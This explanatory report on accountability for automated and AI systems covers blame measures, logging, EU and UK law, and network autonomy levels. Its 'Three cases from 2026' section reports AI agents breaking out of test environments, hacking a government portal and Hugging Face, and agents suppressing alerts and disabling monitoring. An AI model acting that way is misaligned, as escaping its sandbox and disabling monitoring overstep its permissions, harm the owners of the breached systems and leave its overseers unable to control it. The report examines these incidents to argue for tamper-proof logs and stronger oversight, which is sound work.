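A high responsibility score does not imply blame. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen score 1 because the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also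 use what a person should have known, which accounts for negligence. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, so the degree of blame does not fully measure moral blame.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else, a person's average influence on the results of working with a machine. Their formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

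human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. In this model, this remaining uncertainty can come only from the human.

Suppose a machine recommends acting in half of all cases, and a person overrides 10% of its recommendations at random. Half of the final decisions are still to act, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

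−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

which gives a human share of about 0.47. Other habits give stranger results:

| How often the person overrides the machine | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 10% of the time, at random | 0.47 |
| 50% of the time, at random | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

A person scores zero for responsibility when the machine's output perfectly predicts their action. This includes someone who reverses every recommendation and a supervisor who approves everything without looking, although most people would call that supervisor careless. Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets full responsibility.

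Douer and Meyer intend the number as a measure of causal influence, and it is informative when people behave sensibly. They modelled a rational operator who has independent information and the final say over a weapon system. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of the influence fell below 20%. At more than three times, the share was close to zero, because a rational operator would nearly always follow the machine. The share was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it, although the model ignores time pressure, which could matter a great deal here.

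A person can therefore have the right to decide but very little influence on the outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) also distinguishes between the share of responsibility that the model predicts, the share that people's behaviour shows, and how responsible people feel. A court would need to know more, such as whether the person had been careful.

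### Moving accountability to designers and managers

Participants at the 2011 NeTWork workshop, which Marsden summarised, discussed moving accountability from operators towards designers and managers. Boy and Grote divide authority into control and accountability, and want designers to decide who is in charge, and when, before a system enters service. According to *Liability and automation* (2011), liability in air traffic still fell almost exclusively on pilots and controllers, although automation had turned some of their work into supervision.

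The case for the shift rests on incentives as well as fairness. Grote and her co-authors argue that control enables people to prevent harm, while accountability motivates them to do it. A company that has control without accountability may therefore fail to prevent harm, and it has a reason to pass accountability on to an operator who is motivated to prevent harm but can't. They recommend that developers and users negotiate the division of control and accountability, then share information and revisit the division throughout the system's life. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* adds that designers know far more about their systems than buyers do, which is another reason to give designers more of the responsibility.

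The main difficulty is that responsibility for a design is also spread across many people. After the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, a technical pilot well below the executives, and a jury acquitted him. A moral crumple zone can also exist within a company. Designs also become outdated, so for long-lived equipment such as relays, it makes more sense to hold accountable whoever currently has the power to change the setting, and to require that party to review it.

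### Tracking and tracing

A second proposal, meaningful human control, began in debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains both.

The tracking condition requires the people and machines together to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one designer or user to properly understand the system's capabilities and the moral significance of its effects.

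MCAS failed the tracking condition because it kept responding to a faulty sensor when the captain of flight 610 had an excellent reason to keep the nose up. The tracing condition is less satisfactory here, because a Boeing engineer who understood MCAS could satisfy it even though the pilots knew nothing about the system.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for, including a stricter form of tracing. Applied to MCAS, they might have required the following:

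| Property | What it might have required |
|---|---|
| Explicit limits, moral as well as technical, on where the system should operate | No nose-down command when the two sensors disagree |
| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other | A description of MCAS in the manuals, and software that registers when a pilot keeps countering it |
| Responsibility in proportion to ability and authority | Simulator practice, and a limit on MCAS so that pilots can always overpower it |
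| Explicit links between the machine's actions and human decisions | A named person who knowingly accepts the use of a single sensor |

The third property repeats the consistency rule. Under the fourth, people who make a decision should know that they are answerable for what the machine then does, and an investigator should be able to trace an outcome easily to the decisions behind it.

Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors, limited it to one activation at a time and reduced its control over the tail. The FAA required pilots to train in simulators. These changes closely match the first three properties, which shows that those properties are practical, but engineers could also have arrived at the changes through ordinary safety analysis. The fourth property is the most distinctive contribution and the hardest to achieve in a network, where the record of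 decisions is spread across several companies.

The four properties came from discussions among researchers in several disciplines, not from experiments. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral limits are hard to enforce in software and that people disagree about them. Tracking also becomes ambiguous when sub-systems have different owners. During a shortage, a power company, a hospital and a household have different reasons for wanting electricity, and the controller cannot respond fully to all of them.

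### Insurance instead of blame

Under a third proposal, victims of accidents that arise from the system as a whole would receive compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, and the companies involved would carry insurance. In The Long and Short's *Computer says no*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt considers making the operator of a smart grid liable and letting it insure the risk. The aim is to choose a party that can make the right decisions and whose liability will influence everyone earlier in the chain.

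If insurance paid for failures without assigning blame, compensation would arrive sooner and engineers might speak more openly to investigators. But insurance can weaken the motive to prevent accidents. Suppose ten companies share the cost of a grid's failures equally, and one of them could spend €30,000 a year on better relays that would reduce the group's expected losses by €100,000. The group would gain €70,000 overall, but the company would lose €20,000, because its own contribution would fall by only €10,000.

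Premiums that reflect each company's own risk would solve this, but to set them the insurer would need to see relay settings, maintenance records and past failures. Transparency would then have to serve insurers, who have months to study the data, as well as operators, who have seconds.

Insurance is most suitable when everyone took reasonable care. It should not protect a company that hid a known defect, and only an investigation can distinguish these cases. Insurance can therefore take over compensating victims, but someone must still investigate what happened.

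### Does transparency create responsibility?

All three proposals depend on somebody being able to see what happened, but making a system visible does not by itself make someone responsible for it. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* observes that popular discussion presents algorithmic accountability as a matter of openness, on the assumption that people who can see how an algorithm works can call its makers to account.

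Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2018 that seeing a system does not give people the power to change it. Disclosure has little effect if the people who receive it cannot act on it, or if those who could act have no reason to care.

The second 737 MAX crash illustrates this point. After the first, Boeing and the FAA told pilots what the fault looked like and which procedure to use, although Boeing's initial bulletin did not mention MCAS by name. The Ethiopian pilots therefore had information that the Lion Air pilots had lacked. They switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from moving it back with the hand-operated wheel. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, which added to the speed and is the main criticism of them. They apparently switched the electric trim on again,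 and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time. The bulletin had made it easier to claim that the crew knew what to do, but it had not ensured that they could do it.

Warnings and displays can shift liability from the manufacturer to the operator, because the manufacturer can argue that the operator should have noticed them. How strongly a failure to respond suggests carelessness depends on how well a careful operator would have done. Suppose careful operators prevent 10% of a certain kind of accident and careless ones prevent 5%. An accident is then 95/90, or about 1.06, times as likely with a careless operator as with a careful one, so it is almost no evidence of carelessness. If a better design let careful operators prevent 90% and careless ones 45%, the ratio would be 55/10, or 5.5, and an accident would be a much better reason to examine the operator's conduct.

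The viewer may also feel less responsible even as their liability increases. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision-support systems can diminish users' sense of moral agency, which could erode accountability. Someone who only clicks "approve" on a computer's recommendation may feel that the computer made the decision, but after an accident, everyone else may hold that person responsible.

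People become responsible for acting on information when they have the authority, the means and the time to use it. Boeing learned in 2017, more than a year before the first crash, that the sensor alert was not working, and could have repaired it or warned the airlines, while the pilots had only minutes to respond. Before a company holds operators responsible for responding to a new display, it should test trained people with it in a realistic simulation, with distractions and time pressure. If most of them cannot prevent the accident, the duty to prevent it should stay with the people who can change the design.

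## What do law and record-keeping require?

Congressional investigators learned what Boeing had known about the 737 MAX partly from what its employees had written down. Investigators and courts cannot interview a relay or an autothrottle, so for automated decisions they depend on records that someone arranged beforehand to keep.

### What an investigator needs

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
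| Inputs | Flight 1951's altimeter transmitted −8 feet as a valid height |
| Software version and settings | Certified versions of the 737's software reacted differently to false heights |
| Decisions and the rules behind them | The label RETARD could mean either of two modes |
| Commands and their effects | An Amazon program overwrote a new plan with an old one |
| Overrides | The crew before Lion Air 610 did not log that they had switched off the electric trim |
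| Who held authority at each moment | At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS gave opposite orders |

The last record is easy to leave out, because engineers usually log what the machine did. Suppose a car's log shows that the automation switched off one second before a crash. That entry alone suggests that the driver was in charge. If the log also shows when the car signaled the driver to take over, and whether it detected hands on the wheel, an investigator can see that the driver had only one second to respond.

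Recorded inputs and software versions also let investigators rerun a decision under slightly different conditions. At a 2023 seminar reported in *Accountable Software Systems* (Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues), Filip Cano Córdoba presented one such method. It calculates how much a machine could have influenced whether an event happened, and how close its choices were to those most likely to cause it. If both values are high, the method treats them as evidence of intentional behaviour. In a case study, it distinguished "intentional" from "accidental" traffic collisions. Using the wrong software version would mean assessing a different machine from the one that made the decision.

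Raw data is easier to use if software has already compared it with the system's requirements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for removing space debris. The arm had 20 written requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and monitoring software detected the faults that engineers deliberately introduced. The tests also showed that the physical hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

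### Why separate logs mislead

Suppose sub-system A logs a command at 12:00:00.100 and sub-system B, whose clock is 200 milliseconds slow, logs a shutdown at 12:00:00.050. The shutdown happened at 12:00:00.250, 150 milliseconds after the command, and the command may have caused it. In the logs, however, the shutdown comes 50 milliseconds before the command, so B's owner will have to explain why B shut down.

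If every clock is within e of the true time, the order of two events is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than 2e. With clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, two events stamped 15 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order.

To synchronise their clocks, computers exchange messages. A notes when it sends a request (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄), and B notes when it receives the request (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). B's clock differs from A's by

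[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2.

If the times in milliseconds are t₁ = 1,000, t₂ = 805, t₃ = 806 and t₄ = 1,011, the result is (−195 − 205)/2 = −200, so B is 200 milliseconds slow. This estimate is accurate only if messages take equally long in both directions. If the request takes 5 milliseconds and the reply 15, the estimate is wrong by 5 milliseconds. Satellite time signals, or network equipment that measures its own delays, can reduce the error to about a microsecond.

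Clocks also have to be synchronised repeatedly, because a clock that runs fast or slow by 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day. A useful log therefore records when the clock was last synchronised and how large its error might be. Without that information, investigators can sometimes align two logs using a disturbance that both recorded, such as a sudden dip in voltage. In Spain, poorly synchronised clocks left the exact order of many disconnections uncertain even after a long investigation.

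### Establishing order without clocks

Messages between sub-systems can establish the order of events when clocks cannot. The first sub-system attaches a label, called a trace identifier, to a request, and every later sub-system copies it into its own log. If sub-system A labels its command 7F3 and sub-system B logs "shutdown, request 7F3", the command came before the shutdown, even if the logged times suggest otherwise.

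The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described the general principle, causal ordering, in 1978. Events within one sub-system are ordered by when they happen there, and sending a message comes before receiving it. Linking these relations gives an order of events across the whole network.

Each sub-system can record this order by keeping a count of its own events and the latest counts it has received from others. Suppose A's command is its seventh event and A has received nothing from B, so the command carries the counts (7, 0). B has already logged three events, so receiving the command is its fourth, with counts (7, 4), and the shutdown is its fifth, with counts (7, 5). Neither count in (7, 5) is lower than in (7, 0), so the command came before the shutdown. If B had shut down before receiving the command, the shutdown would have had the counts (0, 4). Each event would then have one count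 higher than the other's, so neither could have influenced the other through a message.

Causal ordering shows only that one event could have influenced another. It also misses any influence that doesn't travel in a message. The relays in Spain affected one another through the voltage, which carried no identifier, so power grid investigators still need accurate clocks. An identifier also stops at the edge of a company's network unless the next company agrees to copy it.

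### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

A tester cannot check a contract requirement that reads only "the system shall be transparent." IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved in 2021, defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) up to 5, for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

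For users, level 1 requires documentation that explains how the system behaves. Level 3 lets them ask why the system just did something, and level 4 lets them ask what it would do in a given situation. For investigators, the record starts with inputs and outputs, and higher levels add the system's decisions and then the reasons for them. A system can have different levels for different audiences. A delivery robot, for example, might need detailed records for investigators but only a simple notice for passers-by.

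Under the standard, the customer, designer or regulator decides which levels a system needs. Testers can easily check that an explanation exists, but it is harder to establish that people understand it in time to use it. In the vehicle experiments, people followed bad advice even when the display showed what was wrong with it. The standard's five audiences are all human, so it has no scale for what information one sub-system must give another. A radio network could therefore score well even if its energy-saving application had no information about the other application's threshold.

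### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires records for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, cites delays to technical standards and national authorities. The requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I.

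Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a company sells one unit of an AI controller before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption matters for infrastructure, where equipment often stays in service for decades. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

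Most of the sub-systems described in earlier sections would fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A relay with a fixed threshold does not do this, and neither does a program that follows only rules written by people, as MCAS did. Aircraft and cars also fall largely outside the Act's direct rules, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation law.

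The infrastructure category on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers AI "safety components" used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives one example as an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

An AI system that controlled a grid's voltage would be harder to classify. *Recital 55*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A grid does need voltage control, so on that reading the law would cover a fire alarm but not a voltage controller, even though the controller could black out a country.

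The Act's binding definition, however, has always covered components whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property, and the 2026 amendments keep that wording. They add an exclusion for AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would therefore probably cover an AI voltage controller but not software that only schedules maintenance visits. The Commission's guidelines, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls "a narrow gateway" to high-risk status, are still a draft.

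### Provider and deployer

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build in automatic recording and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Write instructions that cover capabilities, limits, foreseeable risks and how to read the logs | Follow the instructions and monitor the system |
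| Oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Assign suitable people to oversee it |
| Danger | Correct or withdraw the system and report serious incidents | Inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend use |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the people who oversee the system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the consistency rule that authority should not exceed ability. Time is not on the list, although it could count as support. A company could appoint a trained and fully authorised operator who has only 80 seconds to act.

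Proving that oversight happened is also a problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that companies often rely on an organisation chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should prompt them to intervene, whom they should alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The logging duty in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. It lists specific details to record only for remote biometric identification, where the system must log when each use started and ended and who checked the result. For a grid controller, it does not specify how accurate the clock must be or require an identifier that other companies' systems would recognise.

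*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs cannot satisfy the Act when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. A list of inputs and outputs indeed does not show who was in charge, but the legal claim is less certain because it is debatable which events are relevant under Article 12.

The six-month minimum is short for a large investigation. The expert panel on the Spanish blackout published its final report in the year after the event, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them before the panel finished. Investigators need the power to order companies, early in an investigation, to preserve records. The 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office this power, but only over certain systems, mainly those built by the developer of the general-purpose AI model they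 use.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires designs that help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the rule focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. In the experiments on automated advice, a message telling people to check more carefully did not make their decisions more accurate, which supports this objection.

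Article 14 also requires a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. Engineers can usually define such a state for a fire alarm. For a voltage controller, the safe response may be to hand over to a simpler automatic rule, because switching off control could cause a collapse.

The amendments improve the flow of information between suppliers. If another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless the provider clearly ruled out that use. Component suppliers must agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine.

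These duties follow the supply chain, but failures in a network can spread between companies that have never done business with each other. The Act requires a deployer that discovers a danger to tell its provider or distributor and the authorities, but not a neighbouring company whose equipment may depend on the same voltage or radio cell.

### Proving that software was defective

Anyone harmed by an automated system has to prove what went wrong, usually with evidence that the manufacturer holds. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes proving this easier. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. If a state is late, victims cannot simply rely on the directive against a manufacturer, because a directive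 does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a disk or supplies it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If a defect in a product causes harm, the manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless.

A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own software updates introduce, even if the software was safe when the customer bought it. If an update makes a solar inverter overheat and burn down a house, for example, the owner first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.

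The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's introduction counts products that lack a legally required logging function among those that break such a rule. The AI Act's logging duty could therefore affect a compensation claim as well as a regulator's fine.

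Sometimes the owner receives all the records and still cannot explain how a complex program caused the fire. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its connection with the fire, was likely. The court then presumes the defect or the connection, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. This reduces the advantage a company gains from selling a system nobody can understand.

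The directive also requires courts to consider how a product can be expected to interact with other products connected to it, so a manufacturer cannot defend an inverter simply by showing that it worked alone in a laboratory. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies have to divide the cost among themselves.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of personal data. A factory that lost a day's production in the Spanish blackout would have to claim under a contract or another area of law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

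### One company for each automated car

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before any accident happens. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the automation is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person is still responsible for things such as insurance and making sure passengers wear seat belts.

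If the car needs the person to drive, it must give a clear warning and enough time to take over. It must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if nobody responds. The person loses the immunity when the warning period ends. The HAVEit handover described earlier is similar, except that responsibility passed only when the car detected that the driver had taken control.

The company must supply safety information to the government, and withholding that information or giving false information can be a crime. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame. People may speak more openly to these inspectors, but victims and prosecutors will still need their own evidence.

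Most of this system is not yet operating. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation. It also brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026.

The British approach is clearer than the EU's for a driver who wants to know who is responsible, but it would be difficult to copy for a power grid. A regulator could name one responsible company for each relay and solar plant, but the Spanish blackout came from their combined behaviour. The nearest equivalent would be to make the grid operator responsible for that combined behaviour and give it the authority to inspect and change other companies' settings.

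### Three cases from 2026

Three current disputes concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and accessed public and non-public files.

The government made the breach public in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger that OpenAI had taken months to disclose it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may also have been compromised. The Australian side may have contributed to the delay, since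 emails and texts in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) show that Canberra was slow to act.

The delay could have led to a loss of evidence as well as trust. If the portal's owner had kept its logs for only six months, about half that time would have passed before the public disclosure. A company whose agent enters another organisation's system is often the first to know, so requiring it to warn the victim promptly would help more than only keeping logs for longer.

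California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public, and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants the court to order the company to make changes and give up any profits from the practices.

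California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Foreseeability is the legal form of the knowledge condition for responsibility. If the state can prove it, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known what the agents would do. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The case has just begun, and the state's claims are still allegations.

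Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Publishing failures gives material to people who sue the company, so companies have a reason to stay silent. Compulsory reporting would weaken that reason. The October report also shows why a company should store an agent's logs where the agent cannot change them or switch them off.

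In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had entered other organisations' systems. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that both companies had disclosed during the summer that their models had left test environments while being assessed for hacking ability. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. Investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

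*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they intended the tests to stay isolated. The Commission could reply that a test which reaches other people's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory, or that a particular model was already on sale. Whether the Act applies may depend on the exact version each company was testing and when it first released that version, which is another reason to record versions and dates.

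## How much autonomy should agents in a network be given?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided how much the agents that left their tests could do without asking anyone. Telecom operators make the same kind of decision about the software that runs their networks, and they have a shared scale for how autonomous it is.

### Six levels for telecom networks

TM Forum, an association of network operators and suppliers, proposed a common scale for network automation in its 2019 white paper *Autonomous Networks*. The scale runs from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). 3GPP, which standardises mobile networks, has a matching scale that is more specific about who does what. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces the 3GPP scale.

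3GPP divides network management into five kinds of task. Awareness means collecting data about the network, analysis means finding faults and their causes, decision means choosing a remedy, and execution means carrying it out. Intent handling means turning a goal, such as good reception in a stadium tonight, into detailed instructions and checking whether the network meets the goal.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
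|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Both | Both | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | Human | Human |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | Human |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose a radio mast starts dropping calls. At level 2, the software helps find the cause, following instructions engineers have specified, and an engineer chooses the remedy. At level 3, the software helps choose the remedy. At level 4, the software chooses it and applies it.

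A report hosted by Nokia describes the step from level 3 to level 4 as the major one, because people still oversee the decisions at level 3. An engineer can look at a decision before it takes effect at level 3, but may see only whether the network is meeting its goals at level 4.

### Where operators stand

Most operators are still far from level 4. More than two thirds had not progressed beyond level 2, according to a March 2026 report by the research arm of the mobile operators' association, summarised in TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. A small group had demonstrated level 4 in trials during 2025, and most expected to reach it around 2030. Telefónica was still working towards it in August, according to *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (Le Maistre, 2026).

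Announcements make networks seem more advanced. TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that many operators are declaring and validating level 4, though only in "select domains". In November 2026, TM Forum granted more than 35 validations around a single event (TeleSemana, *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas*, 2026). That month, the Malaysian 5G network DNB and its supplier Ericsson obtained a level 4 validation for one task, managing faults in the radio network (TeleSemana, *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4*, 2026).

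Both descriptions can be accurate, because an operator can be at level 4 for radio faults and level 2 for everything else. If the calls drop because of a damaged cable between two masts, an engineer may still have to work out what happened.

Suppliers' figures on network autonomy are marketing, even when they are plausible. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations place themselves between levels 1 and 3. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* reports that 6% have highly autonomous networks and projects that 22% will reach level 4 within three years. The current figures are consistent with GSMA Intelligence's, but both companies sell products for the transition, so IBM's forecast deserves less weight. TM Forum is not neutral either, since it defines the levels, validates claims about them and has suppliers among its members.

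Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reports that TM Forum asked operators in September to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions as they put the agents into production.

### Five axes instead of one ladder

An autonomy level records how much authority people have given the software, but not whether the software can be trusted with it. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades network software on five separate axes. Three of the eight authors work at Nokia's research laboratory, but the paper's conclusions are more cautious than the industry's announcements.

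The table applies their grades to three systems: an ordinary alarm system, Google's B4 (which steers traffic between data centres), and an assistant that uses a large language model (LLM) to draft changes to a network's configuration.

| Axis | What it describes | Alarm system | B4 | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic (0–3) | How the system chooses, from fixed rules to planning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
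| Adaptability (0–3) | How its behaviour changes over time | 0 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Knowledge (0–3) | What it knows about the network, from raw readings to models and past incidents | 0–1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control delegation (0–4) | What it may do without approval | 0–1 | 2 | 0–1 |
| Interface (0–3) | How it exchanges goals and explanations with others | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The LLM assistant ranks higher than B4 on knowledge, interface and decision logic, but B4 has more authority. Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher rank in decision logic is not always better. B4 optimises explicit goals using a model of its network, and engineers can check this more easily than a learned policy.

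The same pattern appears in the LLM systems that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. Of 15 systems, eight only inform or advise, and six can propose actions that a person must approve. Only one, Meta's Confucius, handles routine tasks on its own within fixed limits. It has been in production for two years, with more than 60 applications, but its workflows are still verified before any step that may change the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving LLM agents direct, end-to-end authority over working networks.

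They want operators to specify, for any claim to more autonomy, its scope, the limits of its authority, the network state it relies on, and how the system validates its actions and recovers from bad ones.

### One routing change

Suppose three cable routes connect two cities, and each can carry 100 gigabits per second. The northern route carries 90, the middle one 40 and the southern one 50. An agent proposes to move 30 from the northern route to the middle one, which would leave the three carrying 60, 70 and 50.

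An agent that proposes a change has to state its scope, for example only traffic between two named cities, at most 30 gigabits, and no emergency calls. The agent may draft the change, but a separate controller that the agent cannot alter decides whether to apply it. The operator might let this controller approve changes of up to 40 gigabits and require an engineer's approval for larger ones.

The agent needs current information about the network. If its reading for the middle route is an hour old and the route now carries 75 gigabits, the change would push the load to 105, which is more than the route can carry. The agent also needs some information that does not come from sensors. If a maintenance team plans to close the southern route tonight, the other two routes will have to carry all 180 gigabits, which they can do with little capacity to spare.

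Validation can catch problems that the agent was not trying to solve. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of error, in which a routing update meets its local objective but breaks a commitment elsewhere. Suppose the middle route is longer and would raise one customer's delay from 8 to 12 milliseconds, when the operator has promised at most 10. The controller rejects the proposal, and the agent submits a new one that keeps this customer's traffic on its current route.

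So that the change can be undone, the controller can move 5 gigabits first and watch for five minutes. If more than 0.1% of the data is lost, it restores the old routes. The command to restore them must not depend on the routes that have just changed. In October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, because a bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through. Engineers could no longer reach the equipment remotely and had to travel to it.

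After an agent acts, the operator should have one record that links the request, evidence, checks, approval, actions and outcome. If the agent is later updated, that record may no longer be a good basis for predicting its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a system to reduce the agent's autonomy until the operator has validated the update.

All these checks take minutes, which is acceptable when a cable is crowded. But when a cable breaks, the routers need a new path within a fraction of a second, so engineers have to check the rerouting rule beforehand rather than each time it is used. Zhang and colleagues would leave such fast reactions to controllers whose timing and stability engineers can guarantee, and use LLMs for supervision, which is slower.

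### AI agents and the people who use them

General-purpose AI agents can act on networks their users do not own, by sending messages, buying things or changing settings on other people's computers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user.

As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent. As a consultant, the user lets the agent lead and gives advice when it asks. An approver is involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or a risky step, and an observer can watch and press an emergency stop. Feng and his co-authors treat the level of autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

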